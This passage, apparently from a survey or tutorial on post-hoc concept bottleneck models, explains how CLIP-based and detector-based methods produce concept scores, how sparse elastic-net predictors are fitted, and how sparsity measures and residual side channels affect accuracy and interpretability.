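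The wording of a concept also affects its score. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that rewording two texts without changing their meaning can switch CLIP's prediction between "dog" and "frog", and that models with a larger modality gap are less robust to such rewording. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) suggests that a small shift in a text embedding can move it across a decision boundary. Comparing the scores for "stripes" and "a striped pattern" is therefore a quick way to check how much a concept's score depends on its wording.

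A more serious problem is that CLIP may respond to what usually appears alongside a concept. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, using concepts strongly linked to one class, such as a part of a bird. They compared images of that class with the part, images of the same class without it, and images of another class that never has it. The table gives the average CLIP scores on the paper's own scale. MonumAI is a collection of monument photographs, with concepts such as arches and domes.

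| Dataset | Present | Absent, same class | Absent, other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the group of images without the concept scored higher than the group with it, so 50% is no better than chance. The scores separated the classes but hardly changed when the part was missing. These concepts were all parts of objects, and the result may not hold for colours or textures. Still, a high score for "beak" is not proof that a beak is visible in the image.

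Specialist terms are even harder, as with the blue-whitish veil. In 2022 Yuksekgonul and colleagues hoped that biomedical versions of CLIP would help, but judged the existing ones less competitive because of their smaller training datasets.

### Labels from another model

Text vectors do not work with a backbone that has no text encoder. Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, gets around this by learning to predict CLIP's concept scores from the embeddings of any other backbone, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

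CLIP first scores every training image on every concept, which gives a table *P* with one row per image and one column per concept. A matrix $W_c$, which starts out random, then turns the backbone's embedding into concept scores:

$$f_c(x) = W_c f(x).$$

Let $q_i$ be the list of scores that this produces for concept *i* over all training images, and $P_{:,i}$ the list of CLIP's scores for the same concept. The method shifts and scales each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then cubes every entry. Call the results $u_i$ for the backbone and $v_i$ for CLIP. Training adjusts $W_c$ to make the two similar, by minimizing

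$$L(W_c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \cos(u_i, v_i).$$

*M* is the number of concepts, and each cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1.

Cubing gives more influence to images with extreme scores. A score three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above becomes 1. The objective therefore rewards agreement on the clearest examples of a concept much more than agreement on ordinary images. Standardization also removes each concept's average CLIP score, which had no clear meaning.

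Training stops when the similarity on validation images begins to fall. The method then applies the last of its five filters, which drops every concept with a validation similarity below 0.45. It needs only unlabelled images and a list of words. The procedure took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one GPU, depending on the dataset.

Like the other CLIP-based filter, this cut-off cannot detect CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP gives every picture of a bird a high score for "beak", whether or not the beak is visible, a backbone that reproduces those scores perfectly still gets a similarity of 1.

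Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replace CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever a text prompt describes. Their procedure is as follows:

1. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class.
2. For each training image, Grounding DINO searches for the candidates of that image's class and returns boxes, each with a confidence value.
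3. The method discards boxes below a confidence threshold. A concept gets the label 1 for the image if at least one of its boxes remains, and 0 otherwise.
4. Concepts without a box in any image leave the list. This is meant to remove things that nobody can see, such as "loud music".

A concept layer on top of the backbone then learns these labels with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no questions. For a label *o* and a predicted probability *p*, it is

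$$-\big[o\log p + (1-o)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled with only the concept in that box. This trains the layer to respond to the object rather than its surroundings. The final predictor receives the concept logits, standardized over the training set.

The boxes make the labels easier to check than a CLIP score, since a person can look at what the detector found. But Grounding DINO searches only for the candidate concepts of the image's own class, so every other concept gets a 0, even if it is plainly visible. If "yellow beak" is on the list for one species but not for another that also has a yellow beak, the layer learns to give the concept a low score for the second species, and the score becomes partly a detector of the first. The method also needs the class label of every training image at this stage, while Label-free CBM does not need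 class labels until it fits the final predictor.

### Splitting the embedding into concepts

The methods so far compute each score separately, so they can count the same evidence twice when concepts overlap. A sparse decomposition computes all of an image's scores together by searching for a short list of concept vectors that add up to the image's embedding.

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) turn CLIP's image embeddings into concept scores without any training. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, after filtering. To deal with the modality gap, they subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average concept embedding from every concept embedding, then rescale all vectors to length 1.

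With *z* for the centred image embedding and the concept vectors as the columns of *C*, SpLiCE solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw - z\|_2^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of concepts is from the embedding, and the second penalizes the sum of the scores *w*. In the experiments, λ was around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets, which left 5 to 20 concepts per image. The scores cannot be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" means nothing to a reader. Allowing negative scores made the reconstruction slightly better but made the concepts match human captions less well.

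In the earlier example, increasing the penalty λ removes one of the concepts. With λ = 0, the decomposition of $f = (2, 1)$ gives both concepts their true coordinate of 1. With λ = 0.3 the scores are 0.7 and 1, and with λ = 1 they are 0 and 1. The first concept disappears because the second points partly in the same direction and can substitute for it. A concept missing from SpLiCE's list may therefore still be in the image.

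The method assumes that concepts add up in CLIP's embedding space. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures on one blank canvas and approximating the combined image's embedding with a weighted sum of the separate pictures' embeddings. The best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to an average. The weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the combined image's embedding, so the assumption holds only roughly.

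The lists can be informative. For monarch butterflies, SpLiCE often returned "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation images contained purple flowers. It represented curly-coated retrievers as a mix of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog".

But the concepts leave much of the embedding unexplained. The reconstruction kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but its cosine similarity to the original embedding was often no higher than that of a reconstruction from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly noise. That is plausible, but some of it is probably meaning that short phrases cannot express. On ImageNet, which has many animal species, accuracy rose significantly when they added the class names to the vocabulary.

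PCBM-ReD, the method of Gong and colleagues, turns a decomposition into a classifier. It finds concepts in the network and names them with language models, then selects a set in which no concept vector is a combination of the others. Each image embedding *I* becomes a weighted sum of the concepts' text vectors plus a remainder ε:

$$I = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j c_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{with at most } n \text{ of the } w_j \text{ nonzero.}$$

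Orthogonal matching pursuit approximately minimizes the remainder by adding one concept at a time. It picks the concept vector that best matches the current remainder, refits the scores of all concepts chosen so far by least squares, and repeats until it has *n* concepts.

The method then discards ε and trains a linear classifier on the reconstructed embedding $\hat I$. This classifier is also a concept bottleneck, because

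$$W^\top \hat I + b = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(W^\top c_j) + b.$$

The $w_j$ are the concept scores, and $W^\top c_j$ contains the weights of concept *j* for all classes. PCBM-ReD is designed to produce sparse scores rather than the sparse weights of a PCBM.

In practice the scores are not very sparse. The implementation searches for the best *n* between 650 and the full number of concepts, so a typical image can have hundreds of nonzero scores. The published explanations show only the three largest contributions. With hundreds of independent vectors, a decomposition can reproduce most of an embedding whatever the concepts are called, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the names are right. The method can also work with fewer concepts; in a test on three datasets, accuracy levelled off at about 300 and was still reasonable with 50.

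SpLiCE produces a list of concepts that a person can read, but it loses much of the embedding. PCBM-ReD keeps most of the embedding, but its list is very long. Both methods rely on CLIP's text encoder, although Gong and colleagues note that CAVs could supply the concept vectors for other backbones.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the available labels and on whether the backbone has a text encoder.

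| Situation | Method to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every training image has concept labels | A bottleneck trained on the labels | Whether the labels are right for individual images |
| A few dozen labelled images per concept, similar to those of the task | CAVs | Whether the vector stays similar with different negative examples |
| Specialist images, such as skin lesions | CAVs from expert labels | Concept accuracy on new images from the task |
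| Everyday concepts, no labels, CLIP backbone | Text vectors | Scores for reworded names, and for images without the concept |
| Everyday concepts, no labels, another backbone | VLG-CBM for visible objects and parts, Label-free CBM for other concepts | A sample of the boxes or of the highest-scoring images |
| A collection of images to explore, CLIP backbone | SpLiCE | How much of the embedding the concepts leave out |
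| A CLIP classifier that must stay close to its original accuracy | PCBM-ReD | How many concepts each prediction uses |

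## Fitting the sparse linear predictor

The last step is to fit the concept weights, one for every pair of concept and class. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, which gives about 4.5 million weights, too many for a person to read. A penalty during training sets most of them to zero.

### The objective

Let $s(x_i)$ be the list of concept scores for training image *i*, $y_i$ its true class, and $W_{cj}$ the weight that links concept *j* to class *c*. Training looks for the weights *W* and constants *b* that solve

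$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}\big(W s(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big) + \lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_{c,j}|W_{cj}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{c,j}W_{cj}^2\Big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The second is the elastic-net penalty, which mixes the sum of the absolute weights with the sum of their squares. λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the mix. Label-free CBM and the mechanistic CBM of De Santis and colleagues both use the usual choice of α = 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the absolute values.

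Papers define the penalty differently, so a value of λ from one paper can't be carried over to another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for example, divide the penalty by the number of concepts times the number of classes and leave out the factor ½.

### Why weights become exactly zero

The effect of the absolute values is easiest to see with a single score and squared error in place of cross-entropy. Suppose the score *x* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model predicts a number *t* as *wx*. The loss is then

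$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}(t_i - w x_i)^2 = \tfrac12 (w-r)^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad r = \frac1N\sum_i x_i t_i.$$

Without a penalty, the best weight is *r*. With the penalty λ|*w*| added, it is

$$w = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\max(|r|-\lambda,\ 0).$$

This rule, called soft thresholding, moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.25, a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.05 and one of 0.20 becomes 0.

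In the second case, raising the weight from zero lowers the loss at a rate of 0.20 but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.25, so the best weight is zero. A penalty on squares has zero slope at zero, so a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty ½λ*w*² would turn the same two coefficients into 0.24 and 0.16, and neither would reach zero however large λ is. The elastic net with α = 0.99 gives about 0.052 and 0, nearly the same as the penalty on absolute values alone.

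Cross-entropy has no such simple formula, but a weight still stays at zero as long as the slope of the loss there is no steeper than λα. A zero weight therefore means that the concept adds too little at this λ, though it may still be useful for the class. The nonzero weights also shrink, as in the drop from 0.30 to 0.05, so they understate how strongly the scores and classes are related.

### Standardizing the scores

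The penalty depends on the size of a weight, which depends on the units of the score. Suppose the score for "stripes" has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the training images and the score for "snow" has a standard deviation of 1. To have the same effect on a logit, "stripes" needs a weight 50 times as large as the weight for "snow". The absolute-value part of its penalty is then also 50 times as large, and "stripes" could easily drop out of the model for that reason alone.

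The PCBM score has a similar problem because it divides by the squared length of the concept vector. Doubling the vector's length halves every score, even though its direction is unchanged.

Oikarinen and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues, and De Santis and colleagues all remedy this by standardizing each score over the training images before fitting the predictor. A weight is then the change in the logit when the score rises by one standard deviation. A standardized score of zero means the image is average for that concept, and a negative score means it is below average, though the concept may still be present.

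### The regularization path

The method for fitting these layers comes from work on networks without named concepts. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of a trained network, replaced its dense final layer with a sparse one, and inspected the few features that each class still used.

They fit a series of models, called a regularization path. The path starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is zero, then lowers λ step by step. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time. In their experiments, λ took 100 values, evenly spaced on a log scale, down to a thousandth of its starting value.

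The table shows such a path for two invented concepts with unpenalized coefficients of 0.30 and 0.20. The example uses squared error, uncorrelated concept scores and a penalty only on the coefficients' absolute values.

| λ | Weight of "stripes" | Weight of "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Concepts that enter the model early are roughly the most useful for accuracy. The squared part of the penalty tends to make correlated concepts enter together, and it guarantees a single best set of weights.

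Existing solvers were too slow for data of this size, so Wong and colleagues wrote their own, GLM-SAGA. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for a small batch of images.
2. Subtract the gradient stored for the same images on an earlier pass, and add the average of the stored gradients for all images. This reduces the random variation between batches.
3. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
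4. Apply soft thresholding to every weight, which sets the small ones to exactly zero.

For each image, the solver stores only the prediction error, which is one number per class, because storing full gradients would take too much memory. The model is linear, so the gradient for an image is this error times the image's features.

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 2,048 features, GLM-SAGA computed a path of 100 models in 33 minutes on a GPU. The standard package, glmnet, took almost 13 hours on a CPU. With 1,000 images, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes to GLM-SAGA's 9, so a small bottleneck doesn't need the newer solver. The path for ImageNet took about six hours.

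Wong and colleagues found that about 20 of the 2,048 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. They ran their other tests on the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. This layer was 72.24% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 74.03% for the dense layer. The drop in accuracy was larger on ten classes from Places365, from 83.3% to 77.4%.

They also tested whether people could predict the model's choices. Participants saw five of the features that a layer used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and picked which of three images best fitted the class. Their choice matched the model's in 63.0% of cases with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The features had no names, so this benefit came from sparsity alone.

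Post-hoc concept bottlenecks use the same procedure with concept scores instead of features, and keep the scores fixed while fitting the weights. By contrast, *Take 5* (2023) fits a sparse layer to the features and then fine-tunes the features to regain accuracy. Fine-tuning a concept bottleneck this way could change what the scores measure.

### One linear function of the embedding

In a PCBM, the concept scores are themselves a linear function of the embedding *f*(*x*). Let *V* be the matrix that computes them, with one row per concept. In a PCBM, row *j* is $c_j/(c_j\cdot c_j)$, where $c_j$ is the concept vector. The logits are then

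$$W s(x) + b = W\big(V f(x)\big) + b = (WV)\,f(x) + b.$$

The whole model is therefore one linear function of the embedding, with weights *WV*. Standardizing the scores keeps it linear, because this only rescales the rows of *V* and shifts the constants.

In the earlier example, the embedding was (2, 1), the concept vectors were (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the concept scores were 2 and 1.5. If a class gives these concepts weights of 0.5 and 1, its logit before adding the constant is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5. Dividing each concept vector by its squared length gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the combined weights on the embedding are 0.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0.5). Applying these to the embedding gives the same logit, 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

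A linear probe on the same embeddings could therefore make exactly the same predictions as the PCBM. The bottleneck only restricts which linear functions are possible, and it does so in two ways.

Each class's row of *WV* must be a weighted sum of concept vectors. With eight concepts and a 2,048-dimensional embedding, this is a severe limit, since all the rows must lie in a space of at most eight dimensions. The limit disappears once the set contains as many independent concept vectors as the embedding has dimensions. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has more than twice as many concepts as the embedding's 2,048 dimensions, so its concept set probably doesn't restrict the rows at all.

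The penalty is then the only restriction left. It limits each row to a combination of a few concept vectors, about 35 in that model, and keeps their weights small, regardless of the concepts' names.

The identity also holds for Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM when their concept layer is a single linear map. It fails if the model passes on probabilities instead of logits, or if it computes the concept scores with a sparse decomposition such as SpLiCE, because those steps are not linear.

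### Choosing the number of weights

The builder must then choose one model from the path. Wong and colleagues set a limit on how much accuracy they were willing to lose and took the sparsest model within it. Oikarinen and colleagues instead chose λ to reach their target of 25 to 35 weights per class, where they considered the decisions still interpretable and the accuracy good.

Srivastava and colleagues turned this count into a measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC). For *C* classes and *k* concepts it is

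$$\mathrm{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{W_{cj}\neq 0\},$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise. In the skin-lesion example from the first section, "malignant" had weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and "benign" had 0, 0 and 1.0. That makes two nonzero weights for one class and one for the other, so the NEC is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 34,550 nonzero weights for 1,000 classes, an NEC of 34.55. In a dense layer the NEC is simply the number of concepts.

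NEC lets researchers compare the accuracy of different models at equal sparsity, and Srivastava and colleagues also use it to limit leakage. They mainly use an NEC of 5 so that a user can easily look at every concept behind a decision. They fit 50 models along the path, take the one with the nearest NEC and delete its smallest weights until its NEC is exactly 5.

NEC is an average, so at NEC 5 some classes can have more than five nonzero weights. In VLG-CBM models trained at NEC 5 on CUB and Places365, most classes had about five and a few had more. NEC also counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 1.

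### Sparsity per class and per image

A model can use few concepts for each class and still use thousands for one image, because different classes use different concepts. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2025) defines a concept as active for an image if its score is nonzero and it has a nonzero weight for at least one class. On ImageNet, Label-free CBM had an average of 4,238 active concepts per image, and VLG-CBM had 3,019 even at an NEC of 5. With 1,000 classes, five weights per class make 5,000 weights, enough to give most concepts a nonzero weight for at least one class.

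The selective model adds a filter between the predictor and the concept scores, which are cosine similarities between the embedding and concept vectors found in the network. The best version, Top-K, subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps a fixed number of the highest results and sets the rest to zero. On ImageNet it kept 42 of 3,000 concepts per image and was 79.32% accurate, compared with 79.80% without the filter. Early versions relied too heavily on single concepts, so training also switched off concepts at random.

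With the filter, the logits are still linear in the concepts that remain, but those concepts differ between images, so the model is no longer a single linear function of the embedding. The filter also keeps the same number of concepts for every image, whether easy or hard.

At NEC 5, a user needs to read about five weights to see how one class got its logit, and about ten to see why that class beat a particular rival. The total of 3,019 active concepts matters when a user wants to check everything that could have changed the answer.

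De Santis and colleagues object to NEC for a different reason. When there are few classes, a low NEC also forces the whole vocabulary to be small. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts, but images of a single class can look very different. In ImageNet, for example, "pineapple" covers both peeled fruit and plants in a field.

Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts contributions instead of weights. For image *i* and class *c*, let $u_{j,c}^{(i)}$ be the size of concept *j*'s contribution, ignoring its sign, and let $u_{(m),c}^{(i)}$ be the *m*-th largest of these. Then

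$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\min\Big\{n:\ \sum_{m=1}^{n}u_{(m),c}^{(i)} \ \ge\ \tau\sum_{j=1}^{k}u_{j,c}^{(i)}\Big\}.$$

This is the average number of concepts needed to cover a share τ of the total contribution, and the group sets τ to 0.95. Suppose a class has five nonzero weights, and for one image the contributions are 3.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The total is 5.0, so the concepts must cover 4.75. The three largest contributions add up to 4.8, so the count for this image is 3, compared with 5 under NEC. If τ is 1, the two measures agree as long as no score is exactly zero.

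An NCC of 5 therefore allows a larger vocabulary than an NEC of 5. On skin lesions, which had only seven classes, the mechanistic CBM used 47 concepts at NCC 5 and 29 at NEC 5. The difference was relatively small on CUB (271 and 253) and ImageNet (2,572 and 2,343). The result also depends on τ, since up to 5% of each total can be spread over any number of other concepts.

NCC is still measured one class at a time, whereas Schrodi and colleagues count the total number of different concepts used across all the classes.

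### Explanations that list only five concepts

A simpler way to get a short explanation is to train a less sparse model and display only its largest terms. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by keeping the five largest weights by absolute value for each class, setting the rest to zero, and counting how many predictions changed.

The test included two other methods from 2023, LaBo and LM4CV. LaBo selects concepts written by a language model and scores them with CLIP. LM4CV learns a small set of concepts and connects all of them to every class.

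| Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained at NEC 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

Most VLG-CBM classes had only about five weights to begin with, so keeping the five largest removed almost nothing. Its result is therefore little evidence about the quality of its concepts. The other three results are more informative because they show that the five largest weights per class often don't determine the prediction.

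However, they don't directly measure how often a displayed explanation misleads. An explanation usually lists the five largest contributions for one image, which may not come from the five largest weights. The test also cut the weights of all 200 classes at once, so a prediction could change because another class's score rose or fell.

Wong and colleagues had found a similar pattern with unnamed features. When they kept only the ten largest weights per class on ImageNet, the dense layer's accuracy fell from 74.03% to 58.46%, while the sparse layer's fell only from 72.24% to 69.78%. When they instead removed the top ten, the dense layer still reached 55.22%, almost as much as with the top ten alone, but the sparse layer dropped to 10.84%.

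Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single bird. In the original Label-free CBM, the largest contribution was 1.96, for "a yellow head", while the concepts outside the top five added up to 5.53. After they refitted the final layer at an NEC of 5, "a yellow head" contributed 2.36, "yellow or orange plumage" contributed 0.60, and the concepts outside the top five contributed nothing. A builder who wants to show five concepts should therefore train the predictor to use about five. If the model uses more, the explanation should at least include the sum of the other concepts' contributions.

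## Accuracy compared with the original network

A classifier that can use only named concepts may be less accurate than the network it came from, though the apparent size of the loss depends on how the two are compared.

### A fair comparison

On ImageNet, LaBo's published accuracy is 83.97% and Label-free CBM's is 71.95%, but the two methods use different backbones. LaBo uses a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and Gong and colleagues report that a linear probe on that model, with no bottleneck, reaches 83.90%. Label-free CBM uses a ResNet-50, which reaches 76.13% without a bottleneck. LaBo therefore loses no accuracy relative to its backbone, while Label-free CBM loses about four points. The other eight points of the gap between the two methods come from the backbones. LaBo also doesn't limit how many concepts a class may use, whereas Label-free CBM has about 35 nonzero weights per class.

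A fair test therefore keeps the backbone fixed and compares the bottleneck with two other classifiers on the same embeddings:

- A dense linear probe has a weight for every embedding dimension and class. If the backbone comes from a network trained on the same task, that network's final layer can play this role.
- A sparse linear probe has as few nonzero weights per class as the bottleneck (the same NEC), but its weights apply to unnamed embedding dimensions.

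The drop in accuracy from the dense probe to the sparse one is due to sparsity, and the drop from the sparse probe to the bottleneck is due to using named concepts. A PCBM is a linear function of the embedding, so it cannot fit the training data better than the best dense probe. It can still be slightly more accurate on test images, because its restrictions may reduce overfitting.

### The first results

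In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the jointly trained bottleneck model came closest to the standard network, with an error of 19.9% compared with the standard network's 17.5%. The sequential model's error was 24.3%, about the same as the independent model's. On knee x-rays, the joint and sequential models both had a typical error of 0.418 in the predicted grade, lower than the standard network's 0.441.

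In the bird experiments, the standard network also had a narrow layer with one unit per concept. Removing this layer hardly changed its error (17.3%), so the narrowness did not explain the bottleneck model's lower accuracy. Another network learned to predict the concepts alongside the species, without having to base the species on them, and its error was only 16.2%. The concept labels were therefore useful in themselves, and the bottleneck model lost accuracy because it had to predict the species from the concepts alone.

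Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared PCBMs with a linear probe on the CIFAR datasets, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, and with the original trained network on CUB and HAM10000. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, and AUC for the two skin-lesion datasets. For COCO-Stuff it gives mean average precision, which, like AUC, measures how well a model ranks examples.

| Dataset | Original | PCBM | PCBM with text concepts | PCBM-h |
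|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | not tested | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | not tested | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | not tested | 0.801 |

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the PCBM as comparable to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is fair for COCO-Stuff, CUB and HAM10000, where performance drops by less than three points, but on CIFAR-10 it drops by eleven. The paper also says that PCBMs match the original on both HAM10000 and ISIC with only eight concepts, but in its own table the AUC on ISIC falls from 0.821 to 0.736. The standard error of the PCBM's result is 0.012, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

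Replacing the 170 labelled concepts with a larger set of text concepts closed about half of the accuracy gap with the original network on each of the three datasets where the researchers tried it.

Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.70% on CUB for the same pretrained ResNet-18, not 61.2%, so CUB results should not be compared across the two papers. The two groups may have prepared the images differently.

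### The cost of concept labels

Yuksekgonul and colleagues could train an ordinary concept bottleneck for comparison only on CUB, because it has concept labels. They gave the ordinary bottleneck and the PCBM the same frozen ResNet-18, the same 112 concepts and a linear predictor, and trained the ordinary bottleneck with Koh's joint scheme.

With 50 pairs of images per concept, the PCBM used 11,200 labels and was 58.8% accurate, compared with 61.2% for the original network. The ordinary bottleneck was 62.9% accurate but used more than half a million labels. In tests with fewer labels, it needed about 224,000, or 2,000 fully labelled images, to match the PCBM's accuracy, which is about 20 times as many as the PCBM used.

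This is a large reduction in labeling for a loss of four points of accuracy, though the result comes from one dataset. The count also leaves out the search for examples. An annotator who needs 50 birds with a rare feature may have to look through many more than 100 pictures. The ordinary bottleneck might also have made better use of its labels if the group had trained its backbone too, as Koh and colleagues did.

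Concept labels can also reduce the number of class labels needed. Koh and colleagues found that bottleneck models for the knee x-rays needed far fewer training images than the standard network to reach the same accuracy.

### PCBM-h and its residual predictor

PCBM-h recovers lost accuracy by adding a second predictor that reads the embedding directly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit it in two stages. They first train the PCBM as usual, which gives the concept weights *W* and constants *b*. They then freeze both and train only the residual predictor *r*:

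$$\min_{r}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}\big(W s(x_i)+b+r(f(x_i)),\ y_i\big), \qquad r(f(x)) = W_r f(x)+b_r.$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the list of concept scores and *f*(*x*) is the embedding. A small penalty on the squared entries of $W_r$ discourages large residual weights. Because the concept weights are fixed before *r* is trained, a PCBM-h has exactly the same concept weights as the PCBM inside it, and removing *r* gives the PCBM back.

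Simple algebra explains why the method works. If *V* is the matrix that computes the concept scores from the embedding, the logits of a PCBM-h are

$$(WV + W_r)\,f(x) + b + b_r.$$

If a dense probe has weights $P$, a PCBM-h with $W_r = P - WV$ and matching constants is equivalent to that probe, whatever the concepts are. The accuracy PCBM-h recovers is therefore not evidence that the concepts are good. On CIFAR-100, PCBM-h reached an accuracy of 0.680 with labelled concepts and 0.691 with text concepts, close to the probe's 0.701.

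In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the embedding was (2, 1), and two concepts contributed 1 and 1.5 to a class's logit through combined weights of (1, 0.5) on the embedding. Suppose a dense probe would use the weights (1, −1), which give a logit of 1. The residual then learns the difference, (0, −1.5), and contributes −1.5. An explanation based only on the concepts would still show a total of 2.5 in support of the class, even though the residual cancels more than half of it.

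Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected the residual to matter only where the concepts are insufficient, and tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the PCBM was confident, PCBM-h usually predicted the same class with nearly the same confidence. The two models disagreed mostly on images where the PCBM had low confidence and was probably wrong. The researchers report that every changed prediction corrected a mistake.

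This is reassuring for the easy images. But on CIFAR-100 the residual raised accuracy by 16 points, so it must have changed the answer for at least 16% of the test images. Those are the uncertain cases, where users are most likely to want an explanation, and the concept weights alone cannot provide one. The group accepts that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggests that future work explicitly limit it.

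### Limiting a side channel

PCBM-h belongs to a family of models with a side channel, a route from the image to the class that bypasses the concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe this family with one probabilistic model that includes the existing designs as special cases. They argue that a side channel raises accuracy but reduces interpretability, and that designers had no principled way to control this trade-off. They propose measuring how much a model relies on its side channel and penalizing that reliance during training. In their analysis, interpretability also depends on how complex a function the class predictor can compute, so restricting the side channel is only part of the solution.

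*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out that a residual layer may also duplicate information in the concepts, so that the model can predict with little use of them. The paper tests for this by changing the concepts and the residual separately and observing how the predictions respond. PCBM-h is partly protected because its concept weights are fixed before the residual is trained. But its residual still reads the whole embedding, including the directions of the concept vectors, so it can counteract the concepts as in the example above.

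Another approach is to switch off the entire side channel at random during training, with a fixed probability, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does with its model, CREAM. This pushes the model to use the concepts where it can. The user can later turn the side channel off and get predictions based only on concepts. In the paper's experiments, the side channel mainly helped with classes that the concepts could not predict. Widening the side channel can raise accuracy, but it makes the concepts less important.

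Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the residual but tie it to the concepts by learning a joint normal distribution over both, including how they vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model also updates the residual variables that depend on it, whereas an ordinary residual would stay unchanged. The model was more accurate than competing models on several datasets with incomplete concept sets, and user corrections remained effective.

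A basic check for a PCBM-h is to remove *r*, rerun the test images and report both the accuracy and the share of predictions that change. If many predictions change, the concept weights describe only part of the classifier.

### What sparsity costs

The remaining models in this section have no side channel. Oikarinen and colleagues compared Label-free CBM with a dense and a sparse standard model on the same backbone. The two sparse models in the table have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

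| Dataset | Dense standard | Sparse standard | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On ImageNet, the bottleneck lost 4.2 points of accuracy, 1.8 from sparsity and 2.4 from the switch to named concepts. The loss on CUB was smaller and divided similarly between the two causes.

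On the other three datasets, by contrast, sparsity alone lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points, and the bottleneck recovered about half of that loss. These are the three datasets the backbone was not trained on, so the information about each class is probably spread over many embedding dimensions. A sparse probe can use only about 30 of those dimensions per class, while each concept score is a weighted sum of all of them, so 30 scores can capture more. The losses from sparsity and from the bottleneck do not simply add up in such cases, and a bottleneck that beats the sparse probe may still be much less accurate than the dense one.

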